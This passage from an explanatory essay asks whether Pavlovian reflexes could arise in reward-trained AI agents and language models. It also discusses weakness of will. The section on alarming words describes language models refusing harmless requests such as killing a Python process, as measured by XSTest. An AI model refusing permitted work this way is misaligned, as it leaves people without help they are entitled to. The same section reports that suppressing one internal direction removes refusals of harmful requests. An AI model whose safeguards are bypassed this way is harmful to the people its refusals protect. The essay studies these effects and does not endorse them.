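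The cues were two features of the building: gates and areas without satellite positioning. Gates, such as doors and windows, could lead to places with a clear line to the beacon. In areas without positioning, agents lost track of where they were and measured the beacon's position less accurately. Agents earned 8 points for entering a gate from a place without a clear line to the beacon and lost 8 for entering an area without positioning. They also earned 100 for completing the mission, gained a little for a stronger radio signal, and lost 1.2 for a collision.

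Each agent learned an action value, q, for every move and a separate value, v, for every square. The choice rule then turned v into approach or avoidance:

score(enter a gate) = q + |v|

score(enter an area without positioning) = q − |v|

score(any other move) = q

Here |v| is the absolute value of v, and the gate bonus applies only to agents that don't yet have a clear line to the beacon. Suppose q is 2 for entering a gate and 2.5 for moving along the wall, and v is 1. Without the bonus, an agent using softmax choice with µ = 1 enters the gate 38 per cent of the time. The bonus raises the score for entering to 3 and the probability to 62 per cent.

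Shan and colleagues compared four kinds of agent. The simplest learned action values from experience alone. The second also had the cue biases, the third instead planned by replaying remembered moves between real ones, and the fourth did both. Agents that planned kept a running estimate of how reliable each source of action values was, and relied more on the better one. They also ran each kind of agent with and without a penalty that grew as the battery ran down and time passed, up to about half a point per step.

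Over 40 simulations, the full version settled fastest into a stable way of completing the mission, after about 200 of the 1,200 training missions. Agents with the cue biases also began to pass through gates reliably earlier than purely instrumental agents, which eventually learned to do so too. In one example, a trained group with the biases but no planning finished in 31 steps. The growing cost sped up learning in every version, most noticeably in those without planning.

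Late in training, agents with the biases relied less on planning than agents without them. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the biases keeping agents out of areas where rewards were hard to predict, which made the values they had learned from experience more trustworthy.

The evidence that the biases improve safety is weaker. Shan and colleagues show that planning agents without the biases skirted an area without positioning, while those with the biases turned away well before reaching it. They don't report how many collisions the biases prevented or how much they reduced the time spent in such areas. Most of the gains in speed also appear only as learning curves, so their size is hard to judge.

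The building contained no misleading cues. Shan and colleagues assume that the agents already know which cues are valid, and they report no test with a gate that leads to a dead end or a beacon that the agents can reach only through an area without positioning. Their equations suggest that agents could do badly in such a test. For example, if going through a gate is worth 8 from the square beside it and another route is worth 10, the value of the square might be 9, an average of the two. The gate then scores 17 (8 + 9) and the better route 10. The agent favours the higher score more strongly as training goes on, so it would come to take the gate nearly every time, although its action values favour the other route.

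More experience would not correct this, because the designers fixed both the direction and the weight of the response, and learning changes only v. If the squares in front of a gate became bad places to be, v would turn negative, but the response depends on |v|, so it would still push the agent through the gate. A Pavlovian weight that fell with experience, as in Mahajan and colleagues' agents, would reduce the problem.

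*A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related version in which the agents check the cues first. During early exploration, they record how well they do after meeting each possible cue, and a cue gains positive value only if it reliably comes before better results. This should filter out a gate that is useless from the start, though perhaps not one that becomes useless later. In 60 simulations of a similar search, agents with Pavlovian responses again learned much faster than purely instrumental ones, and their results varied less. The paper reports no test with misleading cues either.

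Of these systems, the fear-driven agents are the clearest example of a built-in response that reduces an artificial learner's reward. The researchers created this conflict deliberately by choosing withdrawal as the response and adding a bonus for it to the choice rule, just as Shan and colleagues did with approach to gates. We can't tell from either design whether training for reward could produce such a response in an agent built without one.

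## Could reward training leave such reflexes in an artificial agent?

Reward training could leave such reflexes in an agent under some conditions, but it tends to suppress any response that reduces the agent's reward. The simulated drones of Shan and colleagues had a built-in reflex. An agent without one would have to acquire the response during training and then keep it.

### What would count as a Pavlovian response?

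The pigeons' pecking suggests a test with three parts:

1. A prediction of reward or punishment triggers the response.
2. The form of the response doesn't depend on its consequences.
3. The agent keeps making the response when it costs reward.

A habit can pass the third part of the test but fail the first. Suppose an agent keeps pressing a button long after the button stopped producing rewards. If a stored preference for the button causes the pressing, the agent should press at the same rate whether it expects a large reward or none.

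The second part needs some interpretation, because neural networks have no evolved reflexes. The nearest equivalent to evolution is earlier training. If a network learned to approach promising objects in one set of tasks, and the current consequences of approaching no longer change that behavior, then the form of the response is fixed in the relevant sense.

Every learner also makes mistakes at first, so a few responses that lose reward are weak evidence of a reflex. The agent must have had enough experience to learn that holding back earns more reward. Schwartz and Williams's pigeons had enough, since they pecked less at the key on which pecking cancelled their grain.

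### Why reward training wears the response down

In the 2006 model, the instrumental scores are estimates of reward. Many artificial agents instead learn preferences, which are numbers that raise or lower the probability of an action and don't have to equal any amount of reward. Suppose such an agent is on an omission schedule, where withholding (N) earns 1 and acting (G) earns 0:

p(N) = σ(θN − θG − κv)

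Here θN and θG are the learned preferences, and κ, set to 4, is the strength of a fixed pull towards acting that grows with the learned value, v.

The agent withholds on 95 per cent of trials when the bracket equals ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. At that success rate v is 0.95, so the pull is 3.8 and the gap between the preferences must be 2.94 + 3.8, or about 6.7. Training can reach that gap because each reward for withholding widens it and it has no upper limit.

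In the model of Dayan and colleagues, the bird with µ at 5 and ω at 0.8 faces the same pull, since 5 × 0.8 is 4. But its action values settle at 1 and 0, so the instrumental side can contribute at most 5 × 0.2 × 1, which is 1, when 6.7 is needed. The bird therefore ends up holding back on only 38 per cent of trials, however long it trains.

The pull still slows an agent that learns preferences. Suppose each rewarded trial widens the gap by 0.2 times the current probability of acting, as a common learning rule would, and v tracks the agent's success. Withholding then develops, on average, as follows.

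| Trials | Withholding, no pull | Withholding, κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 26% |
| 50 | 87% | 54% |
| 100 | 94% | 79% |
| 200 | 97% | 94% |

The agent without the pull reaches 95 per cent after about 125 trials, and the agent with it after about 230. This calculation tends to overstate the pull's effect because it holds κ constant. In a real network, κ would depend on adjustable connections, which the same training would also tend to weaken.

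If κ does stay fixed, the agent has outweighed the pull without removing it. An experimenter could reveal the remaining pull by giving the agent an extra point on every trial, whatever it does. The extra point doesn't change which action is better, so it shouldn't affect the choices of a purely instrumental agent. But it raises v by 1, so the agent that had been withholding on 95 per cent of trials would withhold on only about 59 per cent, until further learning widened the gap again.

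### When the pull would survive

In the simplest case, reward follows a cue whatever the agent does, so training does not discourage the agent from approaching the cue. An agent could therefore learn to approach in tasks where approaching usually earns reward, and keep doing so in tasks where it makes no difference. A network might learn one general rule, "approach when expected reward is high", instead of many separate ones. Whether networks do this is an open question, but it is a plausible way for an approach reflex to form without anyone designing it.

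A pull that reduces reward could survive in an agent that chooses by estimated rewards, as the simulated pigeon does, because the estimates can't grow to offset it and stay accurate. But the pull would have to affect the choice separately from the estimates, which doesn't happen in an agent that simply picks the action with the highest estimate.

Stopping the training early would also preserve the reflex. After 50 trials, the agent in the table still acts nearly half the time. Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it, so a reflex that training had only partly outweighed could persist after release.

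The reflex could also interfere with learning about new cues. Suppose a new cue resembles others that predicted reward, so the agent gives it a value v of 1 before learning any preference about what to do there. With κ at 4, the probability of acting is σ(4), or 0.98. The agent would withhold only about once in 56 trials, so it would have little chance to discover that withholding brings reward. If v can change, the missed rewards soon lower it. At a learning rate of 0.2, five in a row reduce v to 0.33 and the probability of acting to 0.79.

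The agent's earlier learning might also carry over to the new cue. If the full gap of 6.7 carried over, the agent would withhold on 94 per cent of trials from the start. The pull is therefore a problem with new cues when value carries over to them more readily than the preference for withholding does. Training on many different omission cues should teach an agent to withhold more generally, and the reflex would then affect its behaviour less.

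### A pull towards the starting policy

Developers who train language models on human feedback often add a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. This penalty can make an agent keep choosing a worse action, which might look like a reflex.

Suppose an agent starts with a 0.9 chance of acting and a 0.1 chance of withholding, and only withholding earns a reward of 1. If the penalty has strength β and measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities in the usual way, the best compromise is

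p(N) = 0.1 × exp(1/β) / (0.1 × exp(1/β) + 0.9)

With β at 1, p(N) is 0.23, so a fully trained agent still takes the worse action on 77 per cent of trials. With β at 0.1, p(N) is above 0.999.

The penalty makes the agent keep taking the inferior action, but only because that action was common at the start. Predicted reward doesn't trigger it. Giving the agent an extra point on every trial would leave p(N) at 0.23, because both actions would gain equally. Raising the reward for withholding from 1 to 2 would increase p(N) to 0.45.

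A penalty could nevertheless preserve a Pavlovian response that the starting model already had. It limits how far training can shift the balance between two actions, much as the range of rewards limits the scores in the 2006 model. If the starting model acted on 98 per cent of trials with a valued cue, training with β at 1 would lower this only to about 95 per cent. So when a trained model has a tendency that loses reward, researchers should check whether the starting model had it too and whether the tendency changes with expected reward.

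### Small networks that misbehave

Researchers have reproduced the animals' failures in small networks with a single learning rule. Burgos (2007) simulated autoshaping and negative automaintenance. In *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model*, Burgos (2015) then applied the same model to the problem Breland and Breland had with their coin-carrying animals.

Each network had inputs for its surroundings, for contact with a token and for a reward. One output represented the action that earned the reward, and another represented the built-in response to that reward, such as chewing. A strong, permanent connection ran from the reward input to the built-in response. The learned connections all began weak and changed according to the same rule.

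The networks were first exposed to 100 pairings of the surroundings with reward, regardless of what they did. They then had 20 opportunities to earn the reward, which came only when the output for the required action was active enough. Burgos built three versions that differed in how the built-in response affected that action.

| Effect of the built-in response on the required action | Rewards obtained |
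|---|---|
| Inhibits it | 3 of 20 |
| Excites it | 12 of 20 |
| None | 20 of 20 |

All three networks made the built-in response on most trials, and the one that made it most consistently lost nothing, so a strong reflex can be harmless. The first network's heavy losses came from an inhibitory connection Burgos had added to represent interference. The second network had losses because its connections competed for a limited total strength, which left little for those that would have let the surroundings produce the required action.

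The results don't show that the interference would have lasted, either. The inhibited network's three successes came towards the end of its 20 opportunities, so it may have been starting to overcome the interference. Burgos repeated the simulation 100 times but judged only by eye that the reported runs were typical.

Burgos's learning rule also differs from training for maximum reward. A surprising reward strengthens the learned connections throughout the network, regardless of which output earned it. Under an omission schedule, a reward for holding back could therefore strengthen the path from the cue to the response that would cancel the next reward. A rule that compared the results of acting and holding back would weaken that path. One learning rule is enough to produce misbehaviour, but these simulations relied on a particular kind of rule and on wiring that their designer chose.

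### Cheese in a maze and alarming words

A larger network trained purely for reward looks at first like a better candidate. Mini and colleagues examined one in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). It had learned to reach a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the corner and sometimes for the cheese. It was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was close to the point where the two routes split.

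Distance had a similar effect in the 2006 model's maze, where a lit cue captured an agent that came near it. Mini and colleagues also found 11 parts of the network's internal activity that tracked the location of the cheese, and altering them partly redirected the network. Turner and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, later steered language models in a similar way by adding to their internal activity.

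But reaching the cheese had earned reward throughout training, so approaching it could simply be a learned action or goal, and the researchers never penalized the network for approaching it. The activity they altered represented the cheese's location, which is different from expected reward. To separate the two, an experimenter could keep the picture of the cheese the same and change only what it predicts.

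Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, which resembles withdrawal from a sign of danger. Röttger and colleagues built *XSTest* (2023) to measure this with 250 safe prompts, such as one asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Arditi and colleagues later found that suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity stopped it from refusing harmful requests, while adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones.

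A single switch for refusal would give the response a fairly fixed form, but it wouldn't show what activates the switch. Models learn to refuse because training rewards them for turning down dangerous requests, and many dangerous requests contain words like "kill". A model that refuses the programming question may just have failed to distinguish it from those requests. For the refusal to count as Pavlovian, the word would have to make the model predict a bad outcome, and that prediction would have to cause the refusal even after the model had learned that refusing reduces its reward. If a few rewards for helpful answers made the refusals disappear, the refusals would be controlled by their consequences.

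### "Pavlovian" parameters in language models

In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported Pavlovian tendencies in language models. They gave a gambling task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model completed 30 sessions of 90 choices between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. They compared the models with 747 people who had done a visual version of the task.

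Thirty choices in each session involved only gains, thirty only losses, and thirty a gamble that could bring either. Wang and colleagues first calculated the probability, p, that an agent would gamble after comparing the value of the options, allowing for its attitudes to risk and loss. They then added a bias, β, which could differ between gains and losses and did not apply to the mixed gambles:

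p(gamble) = (1 − β)p + β, if β is positive

p(gamble) = (1 + β)p, if β is negative

If comparing values alone gives a 40 per cent chance of gambling, a bias (β) of 0.2 raises it to 52 per cent and a bias of −0.2 lowers it to 32 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this bias Pavlovian approach when the choice involves gains and Pavlovian avoidance when it involves losses.

GPT-4.1 had a positive approach bias and a weaker avoidance bias than the older models. Neither bias differed significantly from that of humans. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move towards more human-like behaviour, but the approach bias did not rise steadily. It was lower in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which both tended to avoid gambling for gains, than in GPT-3.5, and then rose in GPT-4.1.

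Separate biases for gains and losses predicted the choices of people and of all four language models better than one general bias towards gambling did. The language models evidently treated gains and losses differently in a way that the calculation of value didn't capture, but it is an open question whether to call that difference Pavlovian.

In this task the prompt states every amount, so the agent doesn't have to learn what a cue predicts. The bias is also constant within each type of choice, so it doesn't grow with the expected gain. Swart and colleagues model people in go/no-go tasks in a similar way, but in those tasks a cue affects whether someone presses or holds back. Here the agent names one of two options, and gambling has no built-in connection to approach. The certain points could equally be the thing to approach.

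The bias can lower a model's score. One possible choice is between a certain 45 points and an even chance of 75.6 points or nothing. The gamble is worth 37.8 points on average, so choosing it loses an average of 7.2. The models saw the result of each choice, but the reported analysis doesn't examine whether such gambles became rarer with experience. The task also never made gambling the wrong response to a predicted gain in general, since an agent that maximised its expected points would gamble on 75 per cent of gain choices.

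The study therefore shows a difference between gains and losses in described gambles, but it does not examine the main requirements of the test. Its newest model came out in April 2025, so even that difference may have changed since.

### Does imitation explain the result?

Language models learn from human writing, including accounts of how people gamble. A model could reproduce a human tendency from this text without any process like the one that produces it in people.

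In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) found evidence that such a tendency can appear before any training on human feedback. They had four language models choose between slot machines in fixed pairs, then in new combinations. People doing such tasks often judge a machine by how it compared with its partner. For example, they may prefer a machine that paid 20 when its partner paid 15 to one that paid 25 when its partner paid 30.

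The language models showed the same bias in four of five tasks when the prompt identified the machine that had done better, and in two of five when it listed the payments neutrally. Hayes and colleagues also found signs of the bias in the internal activity of a model that had only learned to predict text. Imitation of people is a natural explanation, although predicting text might also teach a model to compare nearby numbers even if people showed no such bias.

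Later training matters too. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on seven psychological experiments and derived ten measures of their behaviour. Models trained on human feedback were, on average, 11.7 per cent closer to people than models without such training. In a game about inflating a balloon without bursting it, versions of LLaMA-2 with and without this training went to opposite extremes of risk-taking. Wang and colleagues also measured attitudes to risk, so the changes between their four models could reflect changes in how OpenAI trained them. They suggest that feedback training contributes, but they compared finished products, so they couldn't isolate its effect.

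Other results suggest that models do not simply copy people, because they learn differently. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared models with people on tasks that include the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which players learn from wins and losses which decks to choose. The models did better than people and learned differently. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models gave too little weight to rare events, as people do when they learn from experience. The models did this more than people, apparently because they relied mostly on the last few outcomes.

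Accurate calculation could also produce some of the similarity. An agent that always maximised expected points in the gambling task would gamble on 55 per cent of choices. GPT-4.1 gambled at close to this rate, and people did not differ significantly from GPT-4.1. Two agents near the same optimum will behave alike even if they make their choices in different ways. This wouldn't explain the fitted biases, but those depend on how the statistical model divides each choice between value, risk and pull.

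Imitation could therefore plausibly explain part of the result, and the study neither confirms this nor rules it out. Running the task on the same model before and after feedback training would help test this. So would using invented symbols whose value the model has to learn from outcomes, because human writing contains no choices involving those symbols for the model to copy.

### Do language models carry a value that could trigger a response?

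A Pavlovian response requires something inside the agent that predicts reward. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou looked for such a signal in models solving problems in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026). They defined the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model would finish it correctly, and trained a small separate network, called a probe, to estimate this value from the model's internal activity.

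The probe could then discard more than 99 per cent of its inputs without losing much accuracy. Before the model had written anything, the remaining units predicted success only moderately well. At the end of the answer, the share of comparisons in which the probe gave a correct answer a higher value than a wrong one was mostly above 80 per cent. Xu and colleagues also found units whose activity followed prediction errors, rising when a step of reasoning unexpectedly improved the chance of success and falling when a step introduced a mistake.

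They next set the activity of the top 1 per cent of value units in a single layer to zero. In one model, this reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across the four layers they tried. Zeroing the same number of random units left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. In one of those layers, zeroing the value units also impaired other kinds of reasoning but had little effect on recalling facts.

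Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Some of the chosen units may have unusually strong activity, in which case silencing them would disrupt the model whatever they represent. There is better evidence that a predictive signal exists than there is for what it does. The signal's existence also weakens the suggestion in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* that language models have no expectations about outcomes, at least for problems with a right answer.

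Having a value signal doesn't imply having a reflex. Xu and colleagues motivate their search with a formula for an ideal agent that balances reward against keeping its choices varied:

log p(a) = (q(a) − v)/τ

Here τ sets how varied the choices are, and q and v include a bonus for variety. The formula subtracts the same v for every action, so v doesn't affect their relative probabilities, just as it cancels out of purely instrumental choice in animals. A network could therefore represent v accurately without v biasing it towards a particular response.

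To detect such a push, researchers would have to raise the activity of the value units and see whether one kind of response, such as committing to an answer early, became more frequent even when it reduced the model's reward. They would also have to check that the change didn't merely damage the model. Silencing the units can't reveal the push, because a model that fails at mathematics doesn't show what a high value would have made it do.

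### An omission schedule for a trained network

Nobody seems to have published an omission test of whether predicted reward triggers a fixed response in a network trained to maximise reward, though one may exist under another name. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a related test for habits. An agent first learned to choose between "lever press", which gave a reward of 1 half the time, and "leisure", which always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, lever pressing stopped giving any reward, and leisure gave either 0.1 or 1.1 with equal probability. After another 750 trials, the researchers measured how likely the agent was to press the lever.

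That design tests whether longer practice makes an action harder to abandon. The agent learned to press because pressing brought reward, and there is no separate cue whose value could trigger the pressing, so continued pressing would suggest an outdated habit.

To test for a Pavlovian response, an experimenter could first train a network in many small worlds where approaching a promising object is usually rewarded. The experimenter would then introduce new coloured cues in new positions. Reward would follow each cue whatever the network did, so the cues would gain value even though approaching them made reward no more likely. If the network approached these cues more than equally new cues that predicted nothing, it would have shown something like autoshaping.

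Approaching one colour would then start to cancel the reward. Approaching a second colour would not affect the reward, and the experimenter would match its rewards to those the network obtained with the first, as Schwartz and Williams did for their pigeons. Training would continue until performance stopped improving. With κ at 4, the equation predicts the following rates of approach, compared with a learner that has no pull and also withholds on 95 per cent of omission trials.

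| Situation | Approach, no pull | Approach, κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission cue after long training | 5% | 5% |
| Matched cue, where approach has no effect | 50% | 98% |
| Omission cue, just after adding a point to every trial | 5% | 41% |
| New cue that already has a value of 1 | 50% | 98% |

The omission cue alone can't distinguish the two learners after enough training. A general habit of approaching objects could also raise approach to the matched cue, so the experiment needs cues that predict nothing, which a habit should affect but a pull that depends on v should not. The extra point is the most direct check because it changes expected reward without changing the advantage of withholding. The network would need some indication that the point is coming, or enough trials to raise v, but the experimenter should measure its behaviour before training can adjust the preferences.

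A second group of networks could first be trained in worlds where backing away from promising objects usually earns reward. If earlier training fixes the form of the response, these networks should back away from a new cue that predicts reward, even when doing so cancels the reward. This comparison would also control for the possibility that the layout makes approach easier than retreat.

With a language model, the experimenter could keep the weights fixed and let the model learn from outcomes in the prompt. At first, an invented word would appear before points arrived. Later, choosing that word would cancel the points. A matched word would again be the comparison. The experimenter would need to use an unfamiliar story and vary which response counts as approach, because the model's training text probably includes descriptions of pigeons that kept pecking and lost their grain.

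## Is this a conflict between desires?

A pigeon that loses its grain because it pecks a key seems to want two things at once. So does a dieter who has decided against cake but stops at a bakery. Whether either has conflicting desires depends on what drives the behaviour and what counts as a desire.

### One goal and two sets of actions

Dayan and colleagues think a single goal is enough to produce this conflict. On an omission schedule, both controllers assign value to the grain, but Pavlovian control can produce few actions to get it besides approaching and pecking.

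Dayan and colleagues apply the same idea to someone who passes a bakery on the way to work. The sight of a cream bun may interrupt the walk, or the whole route may bend towards the bakery. They argue that this looks short-sighted only because approach takes people towards things within reach. Their model gives no extra weight to early rewards. In their maze, the food and the lit cue lost value at the same rate with distance, yet the cue could still lead the agent away from the food.

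The dieter is a harder case than the pigeon because two rewards are at stake, the bun and better health. Both controllers could value health, but only the bun would trigger approach, because nobody can walk up to health. Dayan and colleagues also mention the bakery when discussing approach based on outdated values. If the bun attracts someone who no longer wants it, the two controllers value it differently, so the claim that they share goals is false for that person.

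### Short-sighted goals and steep discounting

In *Animal Spirits* (2004), the economists Loewenstein and O'Donoghue trace such behaviour to the interaction of an affective and a deliberative system. They explain in *The Heat of the Moment* (2007) that each system has its own objectives, and that the affective one responds mainly to short-term outcomes. On this view, the dieter has an affective desire for the bun and a deliberative desire to keep to the diet.

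The psychiatrist Ainslie (2010), in *Recursive Self-Prediction as a Proximate Cause of Impulsivity*, explains such lapses by the way people and animals discount delayed rewards:

present value = value when received / (1 + k × delay)

Suppose k is 1 per day, the bun is worth 4 when eaten, and skipping it brings a benefit two days later that is worth 10 when it arrives. The day before, the bun is worth 4/2 = 2 and skipping it is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so the dieter resolves to skip it. At the counter, the bun is worth 4 and skipping it is worth 10/3, or about 3.3. The preference reverses eight hours before the dieter reaches the bakery. If each day of delay reduced the value of both rewards by the same percentage, the ratio between their values would stay constant and the preference would not reverse.

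Neither explanation fits the pigeon well. Pecking brings no grain at all, not even a smaller portion sooner. However steeply the bird discounts grain that is six seconds away, it is still worth more than nothing. A short-sighted system that chose whatever brought grain soonest would also hold back from pecking. Both explanations would work if pecking were rewarding in itself, as Killeen suggests for acts that lead up to eating, but researchers would then need independent evidence of that reward.

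The pigeon therefore shows that behaviour can look impulsive without any preference for early rewards. It doesn't show that dieters lack such a preference.

### Passing a closed bakery

If the bakery is open, we can't tell these explanations apart, because walking towards a bun also makes it available sooner. Suppose instead that the dieter passes a closed bakery at nine o'clock, with buns in the window, and can get the same kind of bun at work at eleven. The buns in the window are close, but stopping there won't get the dieter a bun any sooner.

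Dayan and colleagues' account predicts that the window will attract the dieter anyway. The dieter might slow down or cross the street to look, and the pull should grow as the dieter gets closer.

In Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's model, surroundings can influence the affective system, so the sight of the buns could strengthen the urge to eat. But the affective system pursues short-term outcomes, and approaching a closed shop doesn't help achieve them. The urge should make the dieter more likely to eat the bun at eleven or to buy something else on the way.

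Ainslie accepts that the discount curve alone predicts no craving here, because the delay hasn't changed. He adds that people also predict their own behaviour. Seeing the buns makes the dieter think giving in is more likely, and this expectation increases appetite, which makes giving in more likely still.

If appetite reflected only the expectation of eating, this loop would soon die down. For example, if the buns raised the expected chance of eating by 10 percentage points, and each increase caused another half as large, the total increase would never exceed 20 points. Ainslie therefore proposes that appetite is itself a rewarded behaviour, which can grow to whatever level is likely to break the person's resolve. Ainslie compares it to a pet that begs whenever it sees food, because begging takes little effort and sometimes works.

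On this view, craving depends on whether giving in is a real possibility. Ainslie cites reports that observant Orthodox Jews, who never smoke on the Sabbath, don't crave cigarettes that day. They do crave them at work, even where they can't smoke, because, Ainslie argues, appetite fades in a setting only after failing there consistently and many times. A learned value could produce the same pattern if people learn that the Sabbath predicts no cigarettes, so these reports don't favour either account. Movement towards the closed window would be more informative, since it would bring the dieter no closer to eating. The self-prediction account doesn't explain the pigeon's behaviour either, because it applies only when self-control holds an appetite in check, and Ainslie thinks this probably happens only in humans.

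Discounting and Pavlovian approach may both affect the dieter. In *Pavlovian impatience*, people pressed more for an immediate reward than for a delayed one they had valued equally, so the Pavlovian pull may be sensitive to delay. Dayan and colleagues concede that people discount steeply in purely cognitive tasks, where no cue prompts approach, and cite a study of how people discount future human lives. Someone who decides at home, with no bun in sight, to start the diet next week is probably discounting the future.

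### What the will does

In the 2006 model, the will suppresses Pavlovian control by lowering its weight, ω. The values stay the same, so a dieter who walks past the bakery may find the bun as attractive as ever. Dayan and colleagues describe this as a form of "top-down quashing", in which effortful planning overrides simpler kinds of control.

Loewenstein and O'Donoghue also see willpower as one system overriding another, but they add that using it takes effort, which a person must weigh against the benefit. Dayan and colleagues point out that if the effort of future willpower is left out, people in this model discount distant outcomes hyperbolically. We therefore can't tell from someone's hyperbolic discounting whether they have one steeply discounting system or two competing ones.

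Loewenstein and O'Donoghue suggest that people with little money may use up their willpower on constant small spending decisions. The idea that willpower runs out is now less certain. The philosopher Neil Levy once used it to explain weakness of will, but in The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, Levy reports losing confidence in it after crucial experiments failed to replicate.

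Ainslie argues that the will arises from bargaining between a person's present and future selves, so it needs no separate faculty. A recovering alcoholic refuses one drink mainly because taking it would weaken their belief that they will stay sober. The same reasoning can save the diet in the earlier example. If the dieter expects to repeat today's choice on the next two days, the three buns are worth 4 + 2 + 1.33 = 7.33 at the counter. Skipping all three is worth 3.33 + 2.5 + 2 = 7.83, so the dieter now prefers to skip.

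Bargaining of this kind fails when people find a convincing exception. A dieter who decides that birthdays don't count can eat the bun without expecting to eat another tomorrow. Suppression fails when the pull is too strong or control is too weak, whether or not the dieter has found an exception.

### Weakness of will

Philosophers have long asked how someone can judge one action to be better, feel free to do it, and still do something else. The philosopher Nora Heinzelmann explains on The Brains Blog that discounting models have trouble accounting for this because, in these models, people choose whatever they value most at the time. The models can describe a dieter who changes their mind at the counter, but not one who orders a bun while sincerely saying that it would be better not to.

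The philosopher Julia Haas (2018), in *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will*, explains such cases by competition between a deliberative system, a habitual system and a "hardwired" system, Haas's term for Pavlovian control. In a summary for The Brains Blog, Haas says that control goes to the system likely to predict value most accurately in the situation, even if another system predicts a higher value. If people's judgements come from the deliberative system, they can judge one action best but take another because a different system is in control.

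Different combinations of systems produce different kinds of weakness of will. Donald Davidson described lying in bed, judging it better to stay there, and getting up to brush his teeth anyway. Haas attributes this to habit. J. L. Austin described calmly giving in to a tempting dessert. Haas suggests that the dessert triggered a hardwired response that removed the alternatives from Austin's planning. A dieter might likewise stop considering walking past the bun once it is in view.

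The evidence for this explanation of the dessert case is indirect. Huys and colleagues found that people stop planning when they imagine a large loss, whereas a dessert is attractive. It is also unclear how the dieter can still judge walking on to be better if they no longer consider it. Haas replies that people may remain aware of options that their decision systems have dropped.

If the more accurate system took control, a well-trained pigeon should stop pecking, but some never did. This is another problem with accuracy-based control, and it also applies to Dorfman and Gershman's rule. The 2006 model avoids it because both controllers influence every choice.

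Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can resist their strongest desire. In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, Haas argues that they can't, because people act on the strongest desire once one system has won control. In *The Puzzle of Synchronic Self-Control and the Divided Mind*, Sripada holds that the deliberative system can block a craving that remains the strongest desire throughout. In the 2006 model, the answer depends on when one measures the dieter's desire, because going into the bakery may score higher until the will lowers ω, after which walking on may score higher.

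Haas would prefer to speak of reward and value instead of desire. This proposal builds on Timothy Schroeder's theory that to desire something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward. If grain is the pigeon's only reward, the bird has one such desire, and its two controllers conflict only in the actions they drive. The dieter desires both the bun and good health, but would have both desires even without a Pavlovian response.

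### Can a reflex be a desire?

One reason to think this isn't a conflict between desires is that a desire for grain should make a bird do whatever brings grain. The bird keeps pecking even though pecking prevents it from getting grain, so the peck looks more like a reflex, such as a blink, than an attempt to get something. Davidson also explained weakness of will by a divided mind, but he supposed that each part had its own supporting beliefs and reasons, which a peck doesn't seem to have.

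On The Brains Blog, the psychologist Agnes Moors describes two standard tests of whether behaviour is goal-directed. The behaviour should weaken when its outcome loses value, and also when it no longer makes the outcome more likely. Pavlovian approach can do well on the first test, as when rats short of salt suddenly approached a cue for it. It does badly on the second, because it can persist even when approaching cancels the reward. Pavlovian approach can therefore reflect what an animal needs without reflecting how to get it, whereas a blink reflects neither.

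Moors adds that a person who acts regardless of one outcome may be pursuing another. Someone who keeps eating when full may be trying to relieve stress. If the dieter enters the bakery for comfort, the conflict is an ordinary one between two goals.

The philosopher Richard Holton and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge think that a state can be a desire even if it doesn't adjust to what a person believes is good. In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2014), they point out that addicts may crave a drug that they consider worthless and no longer enjoy. The craving is intense and moves them to act. It also differs from a habit, because addicts are most at risk when they are thinking about the drug, while habits are most likely to take over when attention is elsewhere.

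Holton and Berridge draw part of their evidence from Cindy Wyvell's experiments on Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, in which a sound that signalled sugar made rats press a lever for sugar. Some rats received brain injections of amphetamine, which increases dopamine release. During the sound, they pressed over 50 per cent more than rats without the drug. Without the sound, they pressed no more than the others, and their facial reactions to sugar showed no extra pleasure. Holton and Berridge conclude that dopamine increased how much the rats wanted sugar at that moment, without changing how much they liked it or expected to like it.

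The rats expressed this wanting by pressing a lever, which they had learned to do, so the state triggered by the sound could drive a learned action as well as built-in approach. A peck may be a fixed response even if the state that produces it is closer to a desire.

Holton and Berridge distinguish cravings from ordinary desires. If someone who wants to visit St Petersburg comes to think that Moscow would be better, the first desire fades. But a craving can persist even when the person believes that acting on it would be harmful. It also leads directly to action unless self-control stops it, which makes it partly like an intention. Self-control often stops it, at least for a while, as when smokers wait until their flight has landed to smoke. In earlier work, Berridge put this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks because people may have it without knowing it or judging its object worthwhile.

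We can't use how a craving feels as evidence with pigeons. For rats, Holton and Berridge use a behavioural standard, by which a rat wants whatever it tries to get. They also interpret the pigeon's pecking as a sign that it desires the key itself, a desire it acquired because the key came before food or water. They compare the pigeon to cocaine addicts who scrabble after white specks that turn out to be sugar or pebbles.

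If they are right, the pigeon does have conflicting desires, contrary to Dayan and colleagues' account. It wants contact with the key as well as the grain, and pecking gets it the key but loses it the grain. The pecking alone doesn't show which interpretation is right. A bird that wanted contact with the key should also learn a new action, such as pressing a pedal, to uncover a key it can peck, and should work less for a lit key behind glass. Experiments in which animals work to switch on a reward cue don't establish that they want contact with it, because goal-tracking rats worked for a lever that they seldom approached.

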